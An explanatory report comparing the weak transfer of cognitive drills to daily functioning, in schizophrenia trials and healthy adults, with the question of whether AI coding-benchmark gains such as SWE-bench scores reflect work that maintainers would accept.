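# Do AI benchmark gains carry over to real work? A comparison with cognitive drills and rehabilitation

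## What it means for a gain to transfer

Transfer of learning occurs when practising one task makes a person better at another task they did not practise. For example, someone who can drive a car learns to drive a truck faster than someone who cannot. Psychologists have studied transfer since about 1900, mostly in schools. It matters in psychiatry because schizophrenia often weakens memory, attention and reasoning, and clinicians offer exercises for these in the hope that patients will then manage better at work and at home. People who build and buy AI systems compare models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they face a similar question about whether a model with a higher score does better work.

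Picture a man with schizophrenia who does an hour of computerised memory exercises most days for three months. At the end a psychologist tests him, and he recalls more words from a list than he did at the start. His job search is exactly where it was. The man is invented, but trials have found something close to this pattern. Bell, Laws and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of focused cognitive training and portable “brain-games” on functional outcomes*, randomly assigned 77 people with psychotic disorders to cognitive training or to simple brain games. The trained group did better on cognitive tests, mostly on attention, and no better at getting jobs over twelve months. (It did score higher on a quality-of-life scale, and everyone in the trial was also getting help with finding work, which may have lifted both groups.)

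For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a shared software project, to review AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. Between two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the number of passing changes rose from 51 to 60 out of 95 tasks, but the share that maintainers would have accepted hardly changed.

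### Near, far and what two tasks share

Any learning involves a little transfer, since no two occasions are exactly alike. Perkins and Salomon (1992) explain in *Transfer of Learning* that the term is useful when someone learns in one context and hopes for an effect in another. Their example is a student who uses correct grammar on an English test but makes mistakes in everyday speech.

Near transfer is transfer to tasks very similar to the practised one, as when a mechanic repairs a new model of car with a familiar engine. Far transfer is transfer to tasks that differ from the practised one in content, setting or purpose, as when a chess player applies "take control of the center" to politics. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, give a laboratory example of each. In a 2-back task, a person watches a stream of items and reports whether each one matches the item two places earlier.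 If practice improved the person's performance on the 3-back version, that would be near transfer, while a higher IQ score would be far transfer. Perkins and Salomon warn that near and far are intuitive notions with no strict measure, and many disagreements about whether training "works" depend on where someone drew the line between them.

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, tested whether practice on one task improves performance on others. People practised marking every word on a printed page that contained both an e and an s, and were tested before and after on marking other kinds of words. In a companion experiment, people practised judging the areas of rectangles and then judged other shapes. Getting better at one task rarely brought an equal gain on another, even when the two looked alike. Thorndike concluded that practice carries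 over only where two tasks have identical elements, and that most tasks share too few for much to carry over.

The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000) describes a college student who practised remembering strings of digits for more than a year and went from about seven digits to more than 70. He knew many winning times from track races and had learned to break the strings into times. When he was given letters instead, he could again remember only about seven, because his method relied on race times and letters can't be read as times.

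An experiment from 1908, which the National Research Council also recounts, shows a weakness in the theory. Two groups of children practised throwing darts at a target under twelve inches of water. One group had also heard an explanation of how water bends light. Both groups did equally well at twelve inches, but when the experimenters moved the target to four inches, the children who knew the principle did much better. The shared element was an idea, not a particular arm movement. Perkins and Salomon accept this and allow identical elements to be very abstract. That makes the theory hard to refute, because one can find some shared element in any pair of tasks after the event. It is still useful to ask beforehand exactly what the exercise and the job have in common.

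### How far apart the two cases are

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn*, tried to replace the single scale from near to far with nine dimensions. Three concern content, meaning the kind of skill learned and what the new task requires of it. The other six concern context: the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting, and the form of the task (written, spoken and so on). They argue that it is misguided to average studies into a single effect size for far transfer, because the studies differ too much on these dimensions to be comparable.

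The patient's two tasks differ greatly in nearly all these respects. He practised with word lists at a clinic's computer, but he needs the skill for vacancies and application forms, at home and in interview rooms. A psychologist tests him soon after the last session, while finding a job can take months. He did the exercise to get a score, and nobody was judging him, whereas strangers judge him throughout the job search, which he is doing to earn a living.

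In the coding case, the field of knowledge, the project and the bug all stay the same, and the automated tests and the maintainers judged the same piece of code. But the tests check only whether the code now behaves correctly, while a maintainer also asks whether the project wants to keep it. The coding case may therefore be a failure of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, rather than a failure of transfer. It is natural to read a coding score of 60% as the share of real bugs a model can fix, whereas nobody offered a word-list test as a measure of job hunting. METR add that the models had one attempt and no feedback, where a human developer would usually revise, so the rejections do not prove that the models lack the ability.

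### Three rungs

It helps to split "did it work?" into three rungs.

| Rung | The patient | The AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Practised exercise | The computer exercises from the sessions | The tasks the model trained on |
| Unpractised test of the same ability | A memory or attention test with new material | A benchmark whose tasks the model has not met |
| Outcome | Functioning: how the person does at work, with others and in daily life | Performance in use: how well the model, or people working with it, do the real task |

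Dickinson, Tenhula and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized, Controlled Trial of Computer-Assisted Cognitive Remediation for Schizophrenia*, measured all three in 61 people, though for the outcome they had to use role-plays of everyday tasks and conversations. Reading their results takes one piece of statistics. An effect size, written d or g, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores. It becomes easier to picture as a chance. Pick one treated and one untreated person at random. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the probability that the treated person has the higher score is

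$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point, and the √2 is there because the difference between two people varies more than one person's score does. With d = 0.38 the treated person comes out ahead about 61% of the time. With d = 0.16 it is about 55%, and with no effect it is 50%, a coin toss. An effect size is therefore a different kind of number from a benchmark score, which is usually a percentage of tasks passed, and one cannot set 0.38 beside a gain of ten points and ask which is bigger.

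Dickinson's trained group beat a group that had done undemanding computer activities by 0.53 on the practised exercises, which is about 65% on the same conversion. The difference was 0.07 on the unpractised tests and −0.12 on the role-plays, neither distinguishable from zero.

Other gains carry over to cognitive tests but not detectably to daily life. In *Neurocognitive and Self-efficacy Benefits of Cognitive Remediation in Schizophrenia* (2018), Bryce, Rossell and colleagues offered 56 people twenty hour-long sessions of either cognitive training or computer games. Among the 43 who completed the programme, the trained group improved more on a standard battery of cognitive tests and still held the gain three months later. The training had no detectable effect on a 70-item questionnaire about everyday living skills, though a trial this small could easily miss a modest benefit. A report that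 this training "generalises" would therefore be correct if it meant the cognitive tests, but would have no evidence behind it if it meant daily life.

Dickinson and colleagues complain that some earlier trials used tests so similar to the training exercises that better scores might have come from practice alone. Benchmarks have the same problem when their tasks get into a model's training data.

### How a model is trained, and what a benchmark is

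A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, developers adjust those numbers until the model predicts well across an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune it on a smaller collection of requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training process adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This last stage looks most like a drill, since the model may try the same kind of task many thousands of times.

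The benchmark in the coding case, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, each built from a reported problem in one of 12 open-source projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. A model gets a description of the problem and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a change. Nobody reads the code to score it. Instead, according to Epoch AI, a program runs two sets of tests. One set should go from failing to passing, which shows that the problem is gone, and the other should keep passing, which shows that nothing else broke. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had published this version of the benchmark, stopped recommending it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls it increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or their solutions have ended up in training data.

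Contamination is only the crudest way a benchmark score can stop reflecting ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes a general problem in which benchmark scores improve while the capabilities they stand for remain uncertain. This can happen without training on the benchmark itself, if a developer chooses training tasks because they resemble the benchmark or raise its score. This report calls that practice "benchmark-optimised training".

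### The comparison as an argument

Set out in steps, the case for treating AI models like the patient runs as follows.

1. Drills (repeated practice of a narrow exercise, without teaching how to use the skill elsewhere) raise scores on cognitive tests.
2. On their own, drills do little for functioning.
3. Drills do more for functioning when clinicians embed them, that is, give them as part of broader practice in which the person uses the trained skill.
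4. Benchmark-optimised training resembles drills in whatever makes 1 to 3 true.

So benchmark gains should carry over to real work mainly when developers train the model within that kind of practice or users make the model part of it.

Drills do not reliably raise even test scores. Mahncke, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a plasticity-based cognitive training program in schizophrenia*, randomised 150 people to either a drill programme of 130 planned hour-long sessions or ordinary computer games. They found no benefit from the drills on cognitive tests or role-played everyday tasks, and suspect that the exercises did not improve the abilities they were meant to train. The programme's maker paid for the trial, so a hostile sponsor cannot explain the result.

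Dickinson's and Bryce's trials give some indirect support to the claim that drills alone do little for functioning. Both programmes combined drills with strategy teaching, and functioning still did not improve measurably. It would be surprising if drills alone did better.

The clinical evidence for embedding comes from adding the exercises to psychiatric rehabilitation, which is structured help with work, social skills and independent living. *Thinking About the Future of Cognitive Remediation Therapy Revisited* (Wykes, Bowie and Cella, 2024) reports larger gains in functioning from programmes that do this. Perkins and Salomon describe an old contrast in literacy research that suggests why it might help. The Vai of West Africa have their own script, which they used for a narrow range of purposes. Researchers found that Vai people who could write it did no better on general cognitive tests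 than those who could not. A study in Russia, where reading and writing had many uses, found large differences. Schooling also differed between the two places, so this is a hint at most, but it fits the idea that a skill transfers when people use it in many situations.

The comparison relies mostly on the resemblance between drills and benchmark training, which depends on why drills do so little for functioning. People may improve only at the exercise itself, as the student did with his digits. In that case, the comparison requires AI models to learn just as narrowly. Alternatively, the learning may spread, but a job may depend on things no memory exercise trains, such as knowing where to apply or finding an employer willing to hire someone with a psychiatric history. Then the comparison requires real software work to depend also on things outside the model's skill, such as a project's unwritten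 conventions. Dickinson's results look like narrow learning, because even cognitive test scores did not improve. Bryce's look more like the second explanation, because test scores improved but daily life did not. Both may well happen, in different programmes, and they would call for different remedies in an AI system.

The conclusion is that gains transfer "mainly" when embedded, because the clinical evidence does not support "only". Specialists in cognitive remediation, the broader treatment that aims at lasting gains that generalise, define it as something that a supportive context makes more effective, which implies some effect without one. Wykes and colleagues state that functioning has also improved in programmes with no formal rehabilitation attached. The analogy therefore cannot support "only" for AI either. One sound trial in which drills by themselves got people into work would disprove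 "only", as would one company where a higher-scoring model did better work with nothing else changed. Testing "mainly" requires comparing the average gain with embedding to the average gain without it.

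## Cognitive drills on their own: trials in healthy adults

Trials in healthy adults can show what drills do on their own, because almost nobody in them is getting therapy or help finding a job at the same time. Some are also far larger than any trial in schizophrenia. But healthy people have less to gain, so a drill that does nothing for them might still help someone with impaired memory.

One of the largest trials recruited viewers of a British science television programme. In 2010, Adrian Owen and colleagues published results from 11,430 people who had taken part online for six weeks. According to The Hospitalist, 4,678 of them practised six tasks involving reasoning, planning and problem solving, and 4,014 practised six tasks in short-term memory, attention, visuospatial processing and mathematics. The remaining 2,738 looked up answers to questions on the internet. The two training groups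 got better at every task they practised. Owen's team found no sign that training helped on tests the groups had not practised, even when a test closely resembled one of the exercises.

A few short sessions a week is not much training, and more of the internet group dropped out before the final test. If the people who stayed were unusually keen, they may have raised that group's average and hidden a small benefit of training. But a longer trial had the same result. *Practice makes perfect, but to what end?* reports on 103 healthy older adults who spent three months on either a commercial brain-training app or another activity. The app's users improved on all its exercises but did no better than the others on tests of working memory, processing speed, attention and language.

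Scientists have drawn opposite conclusions from this literature. In 2014 more than 70 of them signed an open letter objecting to the claim that brain games can reduce or reverse cognitive decline. In reply, 133 scientists and therapists wrote that a growing body of evidence showed benefits from some programmes, including in everyday life. *Do “Brain-Training” Programs Work?* (Simons, Boot and colleagues, 2016) reviewed the 132 articles that the second group cited. Of these, 21 presented no new data, 5 looked only at the practised task, 14 had no comparison group, 6 did not assign people at random, and 15 came from a single trial, ACTIVE. The other 71 were reports of randomised trials, and many of them described the same few trials.

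Simons and colleagues found plenty of evidence that people improve at the tasks they practise, less evidence that they improve at closely related tasks, and little evidence that they improve at distant tasks or in everyday life. None of the studies met all of the review's standards. The review removes much of the reason to think that training works, but it does not prove that training fails, because a badly designed study can miss a real benefit as well as show a false one.

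### What the control group does

Much of the disagreement stems from what the untrained people were doing. A passive control group takes the tests twice and does little or nothing in between, while an active control group spends about as much time on some other activity as the trained group spends on the drill. People who have just finished weeks of training expect to do better and may try harder, and they have often had regular contact with friendly staff. If the control group is passive, any resulting improvement looks like an effect of the drill.

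*Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* reviewed 19 trials in older adults. Nine of the ten trials with only a passive control group reported a significant benefit, as did seven of the nine with an active control group. Of those seven, six found near transfer and only one found far transfer.

Gobet and Sala pooled a much larger set of studies on memory exercises, video games, music lessons, chess and "exergames" (video games that involve physical exercise). Their analysis of near and far transfer covers 332 samples and almost 22,000 people. Before any correction, the average far-transfer effect was 0.12, which means that a randomly chosen trained person would outscore an untrained one about 53% of the time. When they kept only the comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published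 more easily, the average far-transfer effect fell to 0.00, but a near-transfer effect remained.

Control groups account for only part of the fall from 0.12 to zero, which also reflects a correction for publication bias. Gobet and Sala estimate that this bias adds 0.05 to 0.10. They estimate the placebo effect in memory training at 0.15 to 0.20 at most, and found none in video-game training.

Researchers at a laboratory in Padua ran more than ten studies of one memory exercise in older adults, and nearly all of them found medium to large benefits, including far transfer. The control groups had often just filled in questionnaires about their lives. A different study, which compared the same exercise with a demanding visual-search task, found a little near transfer and no far transfer.

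Researchers disagree about whether the type of control group matters. Au and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses and found no meaningful difference between passive and active control groups. Gobet and Sala object that Au's team counted some trials more than once, left out everything after 2016, and mixed near transfer with far. The last objection seems the strongest, because near transfer shows little placebo effect, so including it would shrink any difference between the two types of control. A more awkward problem with active controls is that if two groups do different activities and both improve, both activities may have worked, or neither. Gobet and Sala propose giving the control group an activity that is equally demanding and convincing and lacks only the ingredient under test. None of the nine active-control trials in the review of older adults did that.

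Gobet and Sala conclude that far-transfer effects "do not exist", which is a stronger claim than their data support. The chess result with active controls comes from three samples. Their pooled figures also leave out ACTIVE and the commercial brain-training programmes, for which they say there are too few studies to pool. They dismiss these separately, based on other reviews. The average of zero is therefore not direct evidence about the programme most likely to be an exception.

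### The ACTIVE trial

In 1998 and 1999, researchers in the ACTIVE trial (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly) randomly assigned 2,802 people aged 65 or over to one of four groups. All of them lived independently in six US metropolitan areas. One group trained memory, one reasoning and one speed of processing, while the fourth had no training and no contact beyond the tests. The training consisted of up to ten small-group sessions of 60 to 75 minutes over five or six weeks.

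The memory group learned mnemonic strategies. The reasoning group learned to solve problems that contain a serial pattern, such as a run of letters. Both programmes taught people a method, so neither was a pure drill. Speed training comes closer to one. *Does Cognitive Training Reduce Falls across Ten Years?* describes the simplest speed exercise, in which a person identifies whether a car or a truck has appeared on a screen. The display times get shorter and the scenes more complex as the person improves, and the score is the shortest display time at which the person is right 75% of the time.

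In a second randomization, researchers selected some of the people who had finished at least eight of the ten sessions. Those selected could attend up to four booster sessions at 11 months and four more at 35 months.

Speed training produced a very large gain on similar tests of visual speed, with an effect size of nearly 1.5 straight after training and still 0.66 ten years later. It had no measurable effect on other speeded tasks, such as choosing quickly between responses, so these results fit the ordinary pattern of near transfer.

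In *Ten-Year Effects of the ACTIVE Cognitive Training Trial*, Rebok, Ball and colleagues (2014) report that after ten years, people in all three trained groups said they had less difficulty with daily activities such as preparing meals, shopping and handling money than people in the untrained group did. The effect sizes were 0.48 for memory training, 0.38 for reasoning and 0.36 for speed. About 60% of trained people reported doing at least as well as at the start, compared with about half of untrained people. But when the researchers watched or timed people doing everyday tasks, no trained group showed a benefit.

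The effect sizes also look bigger than they are. According to Simons and colleagues, ACTIVE's researchers calculated them by dividing by the variation within a person's scores rather than the spread between people, so 0.48 can't be compared with an effect size from a schizophrenia trial such as Dickinson's. On the raw 0-to-38 scale, untrained people lost 3.6 points on average over the ten years, and the trained groups lost between 2.3 and 3.1. By then, only 44% of the original participants remained. Of the rest, 40% had died, and about half had withdrawn or been withdrawn by the researchers.

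Simons and colleagues point out that after ten years the memory group reported the largest benefit in daily life, although its advantage on memory tests had gone. If better memory had made shopping and cooking easier, the memory gain should have lasted at least as long as that benefit. They suggest that company, encouragement and growing confidence may explain the reports better than the exercises do, and comparison with a no-contact control group cannot rule that out. This is persuasive, but self-reports still have some value. Among people who already have trouble with daily activities, they help to predict who will end up in institutional care.

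*Effect of Cognitive Training on Daily Function in Older People* reviewed thirteen studies. Several reported that daily activities became easier after training, but none of the thirteen found a change in people's ability to live independently.

### Twenty years of dementia diagnoses

The newest follow-up of ACTIVE measures dementia diagnoses, a more objective outcome than a questionnaire. In *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) linked 2,021 of the participants to their records in Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, up to the end of 2019. They report hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.75 means that people in one group were diagnosed at three-quarters of the rate in the other. When the confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

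| Group | Received a dementia diagnosis | Hazard ratio against no training (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 239 of 491 (49%) | – |
| Memory, everyone assigned | 231 of 516 (45%) | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) |
| Reasoning, everyone assigned | 223 of 502 (44%) | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) |
| Speed, everyone assigned | 223 of 512 (44%) | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) |
| Speed, assigned boosters | 105 of 264 (40%) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) |
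| Speed, eligible but not assigned boosters | 92 of 201 (46%) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |

The headline result is the 0.75 for speed training with boosters. But when participants are compared by their first random assignment, none of the three types of training makes a statistically significant difference, and speed training looks no better than the other two.

The boosted group also had an advantage before its first booster. People had to finish most of the original training to qualify, while the untrained group still included people who would have given up. Baptiste Leurent, a medical statistician whom Spichak (2026) quotes in *Can Brain Training Reduce Dementia Risk 20 Years Later?*, suggests that the untrained group may therefore have been in poorer health. Coe's figures show this kind of selection. Across the three programmes, 52% of the people who did not qualify for boosters later received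 a diagnosis, compared with 43% of those who qualified.

A fairer test compares people who qualified and got boosters with people who qualified and did not, because boosters were assigned to them at random. For speed training, that hazard ratio is 0.81, with a confidence interval from 0.66 to 1.00, on the edge of statistical significance. In Coe's favor, the people who qualified but got no boosters had passed the same filter and did no better than the untrained group, so selection alone does not easily explain the result. But this would mean that the first ten sessions achieved nothing, while up to eight more over the next three years cut the rate of diagnosis by about a fifth, which is possible but strange.

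The other worry is that the result arose by chance. Ackley, another critic in Spichak's article, counts more than 20 statistical tests in the paper, of which two favoured the training. If training did nothing and the tests were independent, 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least two false positives about 26% of the time. These tests overlap, so that figure is only a rough guide. Coe and colleagues consider the risk low because nobody had analysed ACTIVE with Medicare claims before. That answers a complaint about the dozens of earlier ACTIVE papers, but not one about the number of tests in this paper. Their preregistration, the public plan they filed for the analysis, also didn't mention boosters. They call this an oversight, and boosters had been part of the trial's design from the start.

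An earlier analysis also found less dementia after speed training. *A Workshop on Cognitive Aging and Impairment in the 9/11-Exposed Population* reports the reduction as 29% over ten years, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.998. The result only just reached statistical significance, and it is not a replication because it came from the same trial.

Diagnoses in insurance records are useful as an outcome because the people who ran the training had no part in making them, and the records continue after someone leaves the study. But people are diagnosed only if they see a doctor, often because a relative has noticed something wrong. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*, Susan Kohlhaas of Alzheimer's Research UK calls the findings encouraging but says they do not show that brain training can prevent dementia.

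If the effect is real, Coe and colleagues offer several reasons why speed training might differ from memory and reasoning training. It adapted to each person, kept getting harder and made people divide their attention. It also built a skill through repetition, whereas the memory and reasoning groups had to remember a strategy and choose to apply it. These reasons are plausible, but the full groups do not show the difference they are meant to explain. A real effect would also count against the view that teaching strategies is what makes training transfer, since the programme closest to a plain drill would have done best.

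Even speed training involved more than drills. Trainers led it in groups, and participants discussed how better divided attention might help with tasks such as driving. ACTIVE's researchers also reported a driving benefit, about half as many at-fault crashes among a subset of active drivers, but Simons and colleagues note that the overall risk of a crash was not substantially lower. Karlene Ball, one of ACTIVE's researchers, owns stock in the company that now sells the speed training.

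Gross and Rebok worked on ACTIVE, and Boot helped write the critical review of brain training. In *Novel Findings Two Decades Following Cognitive Training* (2019), the three write that such training "usually fails to demonstrate transfer" to unpractised abilities or everyday functioning. "Usually" seems right, because before concluding that training never transfers, someone would have to repeat the boosted speed training against a convincing active control, with dementia named in advance as the outcome, and find no effect. The average programme of drills alone probably does little for functioning, and an AI developer who reasons from this should expect broad gains from narrow practice to be rare but possible.

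## Cognitive remediation with and without rehabilitation

Clinicians have trained attention and memory in people with schizophrenia since about 1970, and for most of that time nobody could show that it helped in daily life. In 2002 Pilling and colleagues pooled five randomised trials and found no benefit even on tests of attention and memory. According to *Current Status of Cognitive Remediation for Psychiatric Disorders*, they concluded that the treatment was unsuitable for clinical use. Other early reviews found modest gains on cognitive tests and none in functioning, but few trials had measured functioning.

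McGurk, Twamley and colleagues (2007) had more trials to analyse. In *A Meta-Analysis of Cognitive Remediation in Schizophrenia*, they predicted that training would improve functioning more when patients were also getting psychiatric rehabilitation, and their results supported this. A later paper, *The Integration of Cognitive Remediation Therapy into the Whole Psychosocial Rehabilitation Process*, makes the stronger claim that training affects functioning "only when the intervention is part of a broader psychosocial rehabilitation program". The claim is milder in *Metacognition and Self-Disturbances in Schizophrenia* (2026), which says functioning improves "most consistently" in combined programmes.

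### What patients do and what researchers measure

*A Meta-Analysis of Cognitive Remediation for Schizophrenia* (Wykes, Huddy and colleagues, 2011) pooled 40 studies, in which treatment averaged 32 hours over about 17 weeks. About half of the programmes used only drills, and patients found a better method by chance or not at all. The others also taught strategies. For example, a patient might learn to recognise situations in which they forget things, then learn a mnemonic and try it in daily life.

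Taylor, Cella and Wykes (2025) describe a programme of the second kind in *Cognitive Remediation Is an Evidence-Based Psychological Therapy*. In their 40-session treatment, CIRCuiTS, the therapist and patient start with the patient's goals and identify the cognitive difficulties in the way. The computer exercises resemble everyday tasks, such as remembering a shopping list, and the patient plans an approach, monitors how it goes and evaluates it afterwards. Taylor and her co-authors complain that people confuse this kind of programme with brain training, which repeats memory games without teaching other ways to solve a problem.

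When researchers sort trials into those "with" and "without" rehabilitation, "without" means that no programme such as social skills training or supported employment (help with finding and keeping an ordinary paid job) ran alongside the exercises. Most of these trials still involve more than drills, and many include a therapist and strategy teaching.

Researchers usually measure cognition with a battery of short tests. One widely used battery has ten tests, covering speed, attention, working memory, verbal and visual learning, problem solving and social cognition. Functioning is harder to measure. *Social Functioning Interventions in Psychosis* summarises a trial of 157 outpatients in China in which Zhu and colleagues used both role-plays of everyday tasks and an interviewer's rating of how well each person was managing. After 12 weeks of computerised training, the trained group did better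 than people in usual care on the cognitive battery and the interviewer's rating.

Other trials measure employment or patients' satisfaction with their lives. In the 2011 meta-analysis, 19 studies measured functioning, using 16 different instruments. An average effect on "functioning" therefore combines outcomes as different as paid work and better conversations in a role-play.

### Three estimates of the same gap

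A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many trials and gives more weight to the more precise ones. McGurk's team pooled 26 randomised trials with 1,151 patients and found an average effect of 0.41 on cognition and about 0.35 on functioning. The effect on functioning was 0.47 in trials where patients also got rehabilitation and 0.05 in trials where they didn't. Effects on overall cognition hardly varied from trial to trial, so the trials seemed to differ in how much the cognitive gain carried over to functioning rather than in the size of the gain. But only 11 trials had measured functioning, so there were only a few in each group.

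Four years later, Wykes and Huddy's team reviewed 40 studies with 2,104 people. The effect on functioning was 0.59 with rehabilitation and 0.28 without it. Within the rehabilitation group, the average effect was 0.8 in the four studies that combined drills with strategy teaching and 0.3 in the four that used drills only.

Drills did no better inside rehabilitation, at 0.3, than drill programmes did overall, with and without rehabilitation, at an average of 0.34 in the same analysis. This counts against the idea that rehabilitation makes drills useful, but four studies are too few to settle the question, and the interval around the 0.34 runs from below zero to 0.78. Still, the evidence for combining cognitive remediation with rehabilitation comes largely from programmes that teach strategies, whereas the comparison with AI models is based on drills.

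The largest analysis, *Effectiveness, Core Elements, and Moderators of Response of Cognitive Remediation for Schizophrenia* (Vita, Barlati and colleagues, 2021), pooled 130 trials with 8,851 people. The overall effects were 0.29 on cognition and 0.22 on functioning, smaller than previously reported. The effect on functioning was 0.38 when remediation was combined with rehabilitation and 0.16 when it was not.

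| Meta-analysis | Studies in total | Effect on functioning with rehabilitation (95% interval) | Without rehabilitation (95% interval) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGurk and colleagues, 2007 | 26 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Wykes, Huddy and colleagues, 2011 | 40 | 0.59 (0.30 to 0.88) | 0.28 (−0.02 to 0.58) | 0.31 |
| Vita and colleagues, 2021 | 130 | 0.38 (0.26 to 0.50) | 0.16 (0.08 to 0.23) | 0.22 |

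The gap has roughly halved as trials have accumulated. The later analyses include many of the earlier trials, so the three rows are not independent confirmations. The teams also overlap, with McGurk on the first two analyses and Wykes on the last two. Both have run trials of their own.

It is easy to misread what these numbers compare. In the rehabilitation trials, the control group normally gets the rehabilitation as well, and only the treated group gets the exercises. The 0.38 is therefore what the exercises add to rehabilitation, and the benefit of rehabilitation itself is not in it. If *F* is average functioning, the claim about embedding is that the following quantity is above zero:

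$$(F_{\text{both}} - F_{\text{rehabilitation}}) - (F_{\text{exercises}} - F_{\text{neither}})$$

The two brackets come from different sets of randomised trials. Each trial randomly assigned who got the exercises, but whether a trial included rehabilitation was not random, so the trials that included it may differ from the rest in many other ways.

### Working the comparison by hand

Before asking what else might explain the gap, it is worth checking that it is larger than luck would produce. A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray if researchers could repeat the whole exercise. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so anyone can recover the standard errors from the published intervals. For Vita's two groups they are 0.24 ÷ 3.92 = 0.061 and 0.15 ÷ 3.92 = 0.038. The standard error of the gap is then

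$$\sqrt{0.061^2 + 0.038^2} \approx 0.072.$$

The gap of 0.22 is about three times its standard error. Squaring that ratio gives roughly 9.3, which should match the chi-square statistic for the difference between the groups. Vita's team report 9.11, and rounding in the published intervals can account for the discrepancy. If rehabilitation made no difference, a gap at least this big would turn up about three times in a thousand. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 0.08 to 0.36, so the true gap could be quite small.

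The 2011 analysis does not pass the same check. Its standard errors come out at 0.148 and 0.153, and the standard error of the gap at 0.213. The gap of 0.31 is then only about one and a half standard errors, which gives a statistic of 2.1 and a p-value near 0.15. Wykes and Huddy's team report 5.51 and a p-value of 0.02. (The 2.1 is a recalculation from their published intervals, and they do not report it themselves.)

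One possible reason is that their test treated all the trials in a group as measuring a single true effect, while their intervals allow the effect to vary between trials. They may also have made a mistake, since 5.51 rounds to the 5.5 that McGurk's team reported for the same comparison in 2007, though this could be coincidence. Either way, the 2011 intervals are compatible with no gap, and the statistical evidence for one comes mostly from Vita. The test statistic for the difference between strategy teaching and drills within rehabilitation also falls, from a reported 6.6 to about 4.1, but stays just above the usual significance threshold of 3.84.

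### What else could produce the gap

Age could also have explained the larger gains in the rehabilitation studies in the 2007 analysis. The effect on functioning was 0.55 in studies of older patients and 0.18 in studies of younger ones, and the rehabilitation studies tended to have older patients. Eleven trials were too few to separate the effect of age from that of rehabilitation. Vita's team later found no relationship between age and functional benefit across 95 comparisons, so age is now a poor explanation.

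How Vita's team arrived at their result is more of a concern. They set out to test four ingredients that experts consider essential: a trained therapist, at least 20 hours of practice, strategy teaching, and techniques for transferring skills to everyday life. Transfer techniques made no detectable difference. Programmes that used them had an effect on functioning of 0.24, compared with 0.20 for programmes that did not. The large gap appeared only after this, when the researchers narrowed the definition from any transfer technique to psychiatric rehabilitation.

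Redefining an ingredient after it has failed a test can easily produce a false pattern. In Vita's favour, the narrower definition already existed, and McGurk's team had predicted the same gap fourteen years earlier, before running their own analysis.

If the gap is real, the failure of the broader definition suggests that talking about how to use a skill elsewhere adds little, whereas rehabilitation alongside cognitive remediation may add a good deal. Of Vita's 66 comparisons with some transfer technique, 26 had rehabilitation. The other 40 used something lighter, which in this field can mean a group discussion about using strategies at home. If every comparison counted equally, those 40 would average about 0.15, slightly below the programmes with no transfer technique. This is only a rough guide, because the real averages give more weight to precise trials.

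But rehabilitation programmes also tend to have the other ingredients. Of the 39 programmes in Vita's collection that included rehabilitation, 29 also had a therapist, substantial practice and strategy teaching. Programmes with all four ingredients had an effect on functioning of 0.43, from 20 comparisons. By the same rough arithmetic, the six comparisons that had rehabilitation but lacked some other ingredient would average only about 0.2, hardly better than no rehabilitation. Six comparisons are too few to prove anything, but rehabilitation may work only when combined with the other ingredients, or the gap may partly reflect programmes that were better in general. Vita's team acknowledge that their method could not separate the effects of ingredients that occur together. Trials that add or remove one component at a time are better suited to separating them.

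The effect on functioning also differed with blinding, that is, with whether the person rating the outcome knew who had the training. It was 0.38 in open trials and 0.17 in blinded ones, a difference almost exactly as large as the one for rehabilitation. If rehabilitation trials were more often open, some of their advantage could come from raters who hoped the training had worked. Against this, overall trial quality did not vary with the kind of treatment, and programmes with all the ingredients kept their advantage when the researchers looked only at the better-conducted trials. But overall quality is not the same as blinding, and only 23 of the 130 trials both used blinding and explained how. The 2011 analysis found no effect of blinding on functioning (0.43 in blinded trials and 0.41 in the others), but it had far fewer trials.

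Longer programmes also had larger effects on functioning, and each extra week was associated with an increase of 0.006. Length could explain part of the 0.22 gap, but probably not most of it. To produce the whole gap, the rehabilitation programmes would have had to run about 37 weeks longer than the others, and the average programme lasted 15 weeks.

The choice of control group, a concern in the trials in healthy adults, seems to matter less here. In Vita's analysis, the effect on functioning was 0.23 compared with usual care and 0.21 compared with activities designed to match the training in time and attention.

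### From the cognitive gain to the functional one

"Transfer" implies that people function better because their cognition has improved. If rehabilitation only helped people use their cognitive gains, those gains should be the same size with and without it. In Vita's analysis, they were 0.37 with rehabilitation and 0.26 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The ratio of functional gain to cognitive gain is about 1.0 with rehabilitation and 0.6 without, so larger cognitive gains would explain only part of the difference in functional gains. These ratios come from overlapping but different sets of trials, and a ratio alone cannot show that one gain caused the other.

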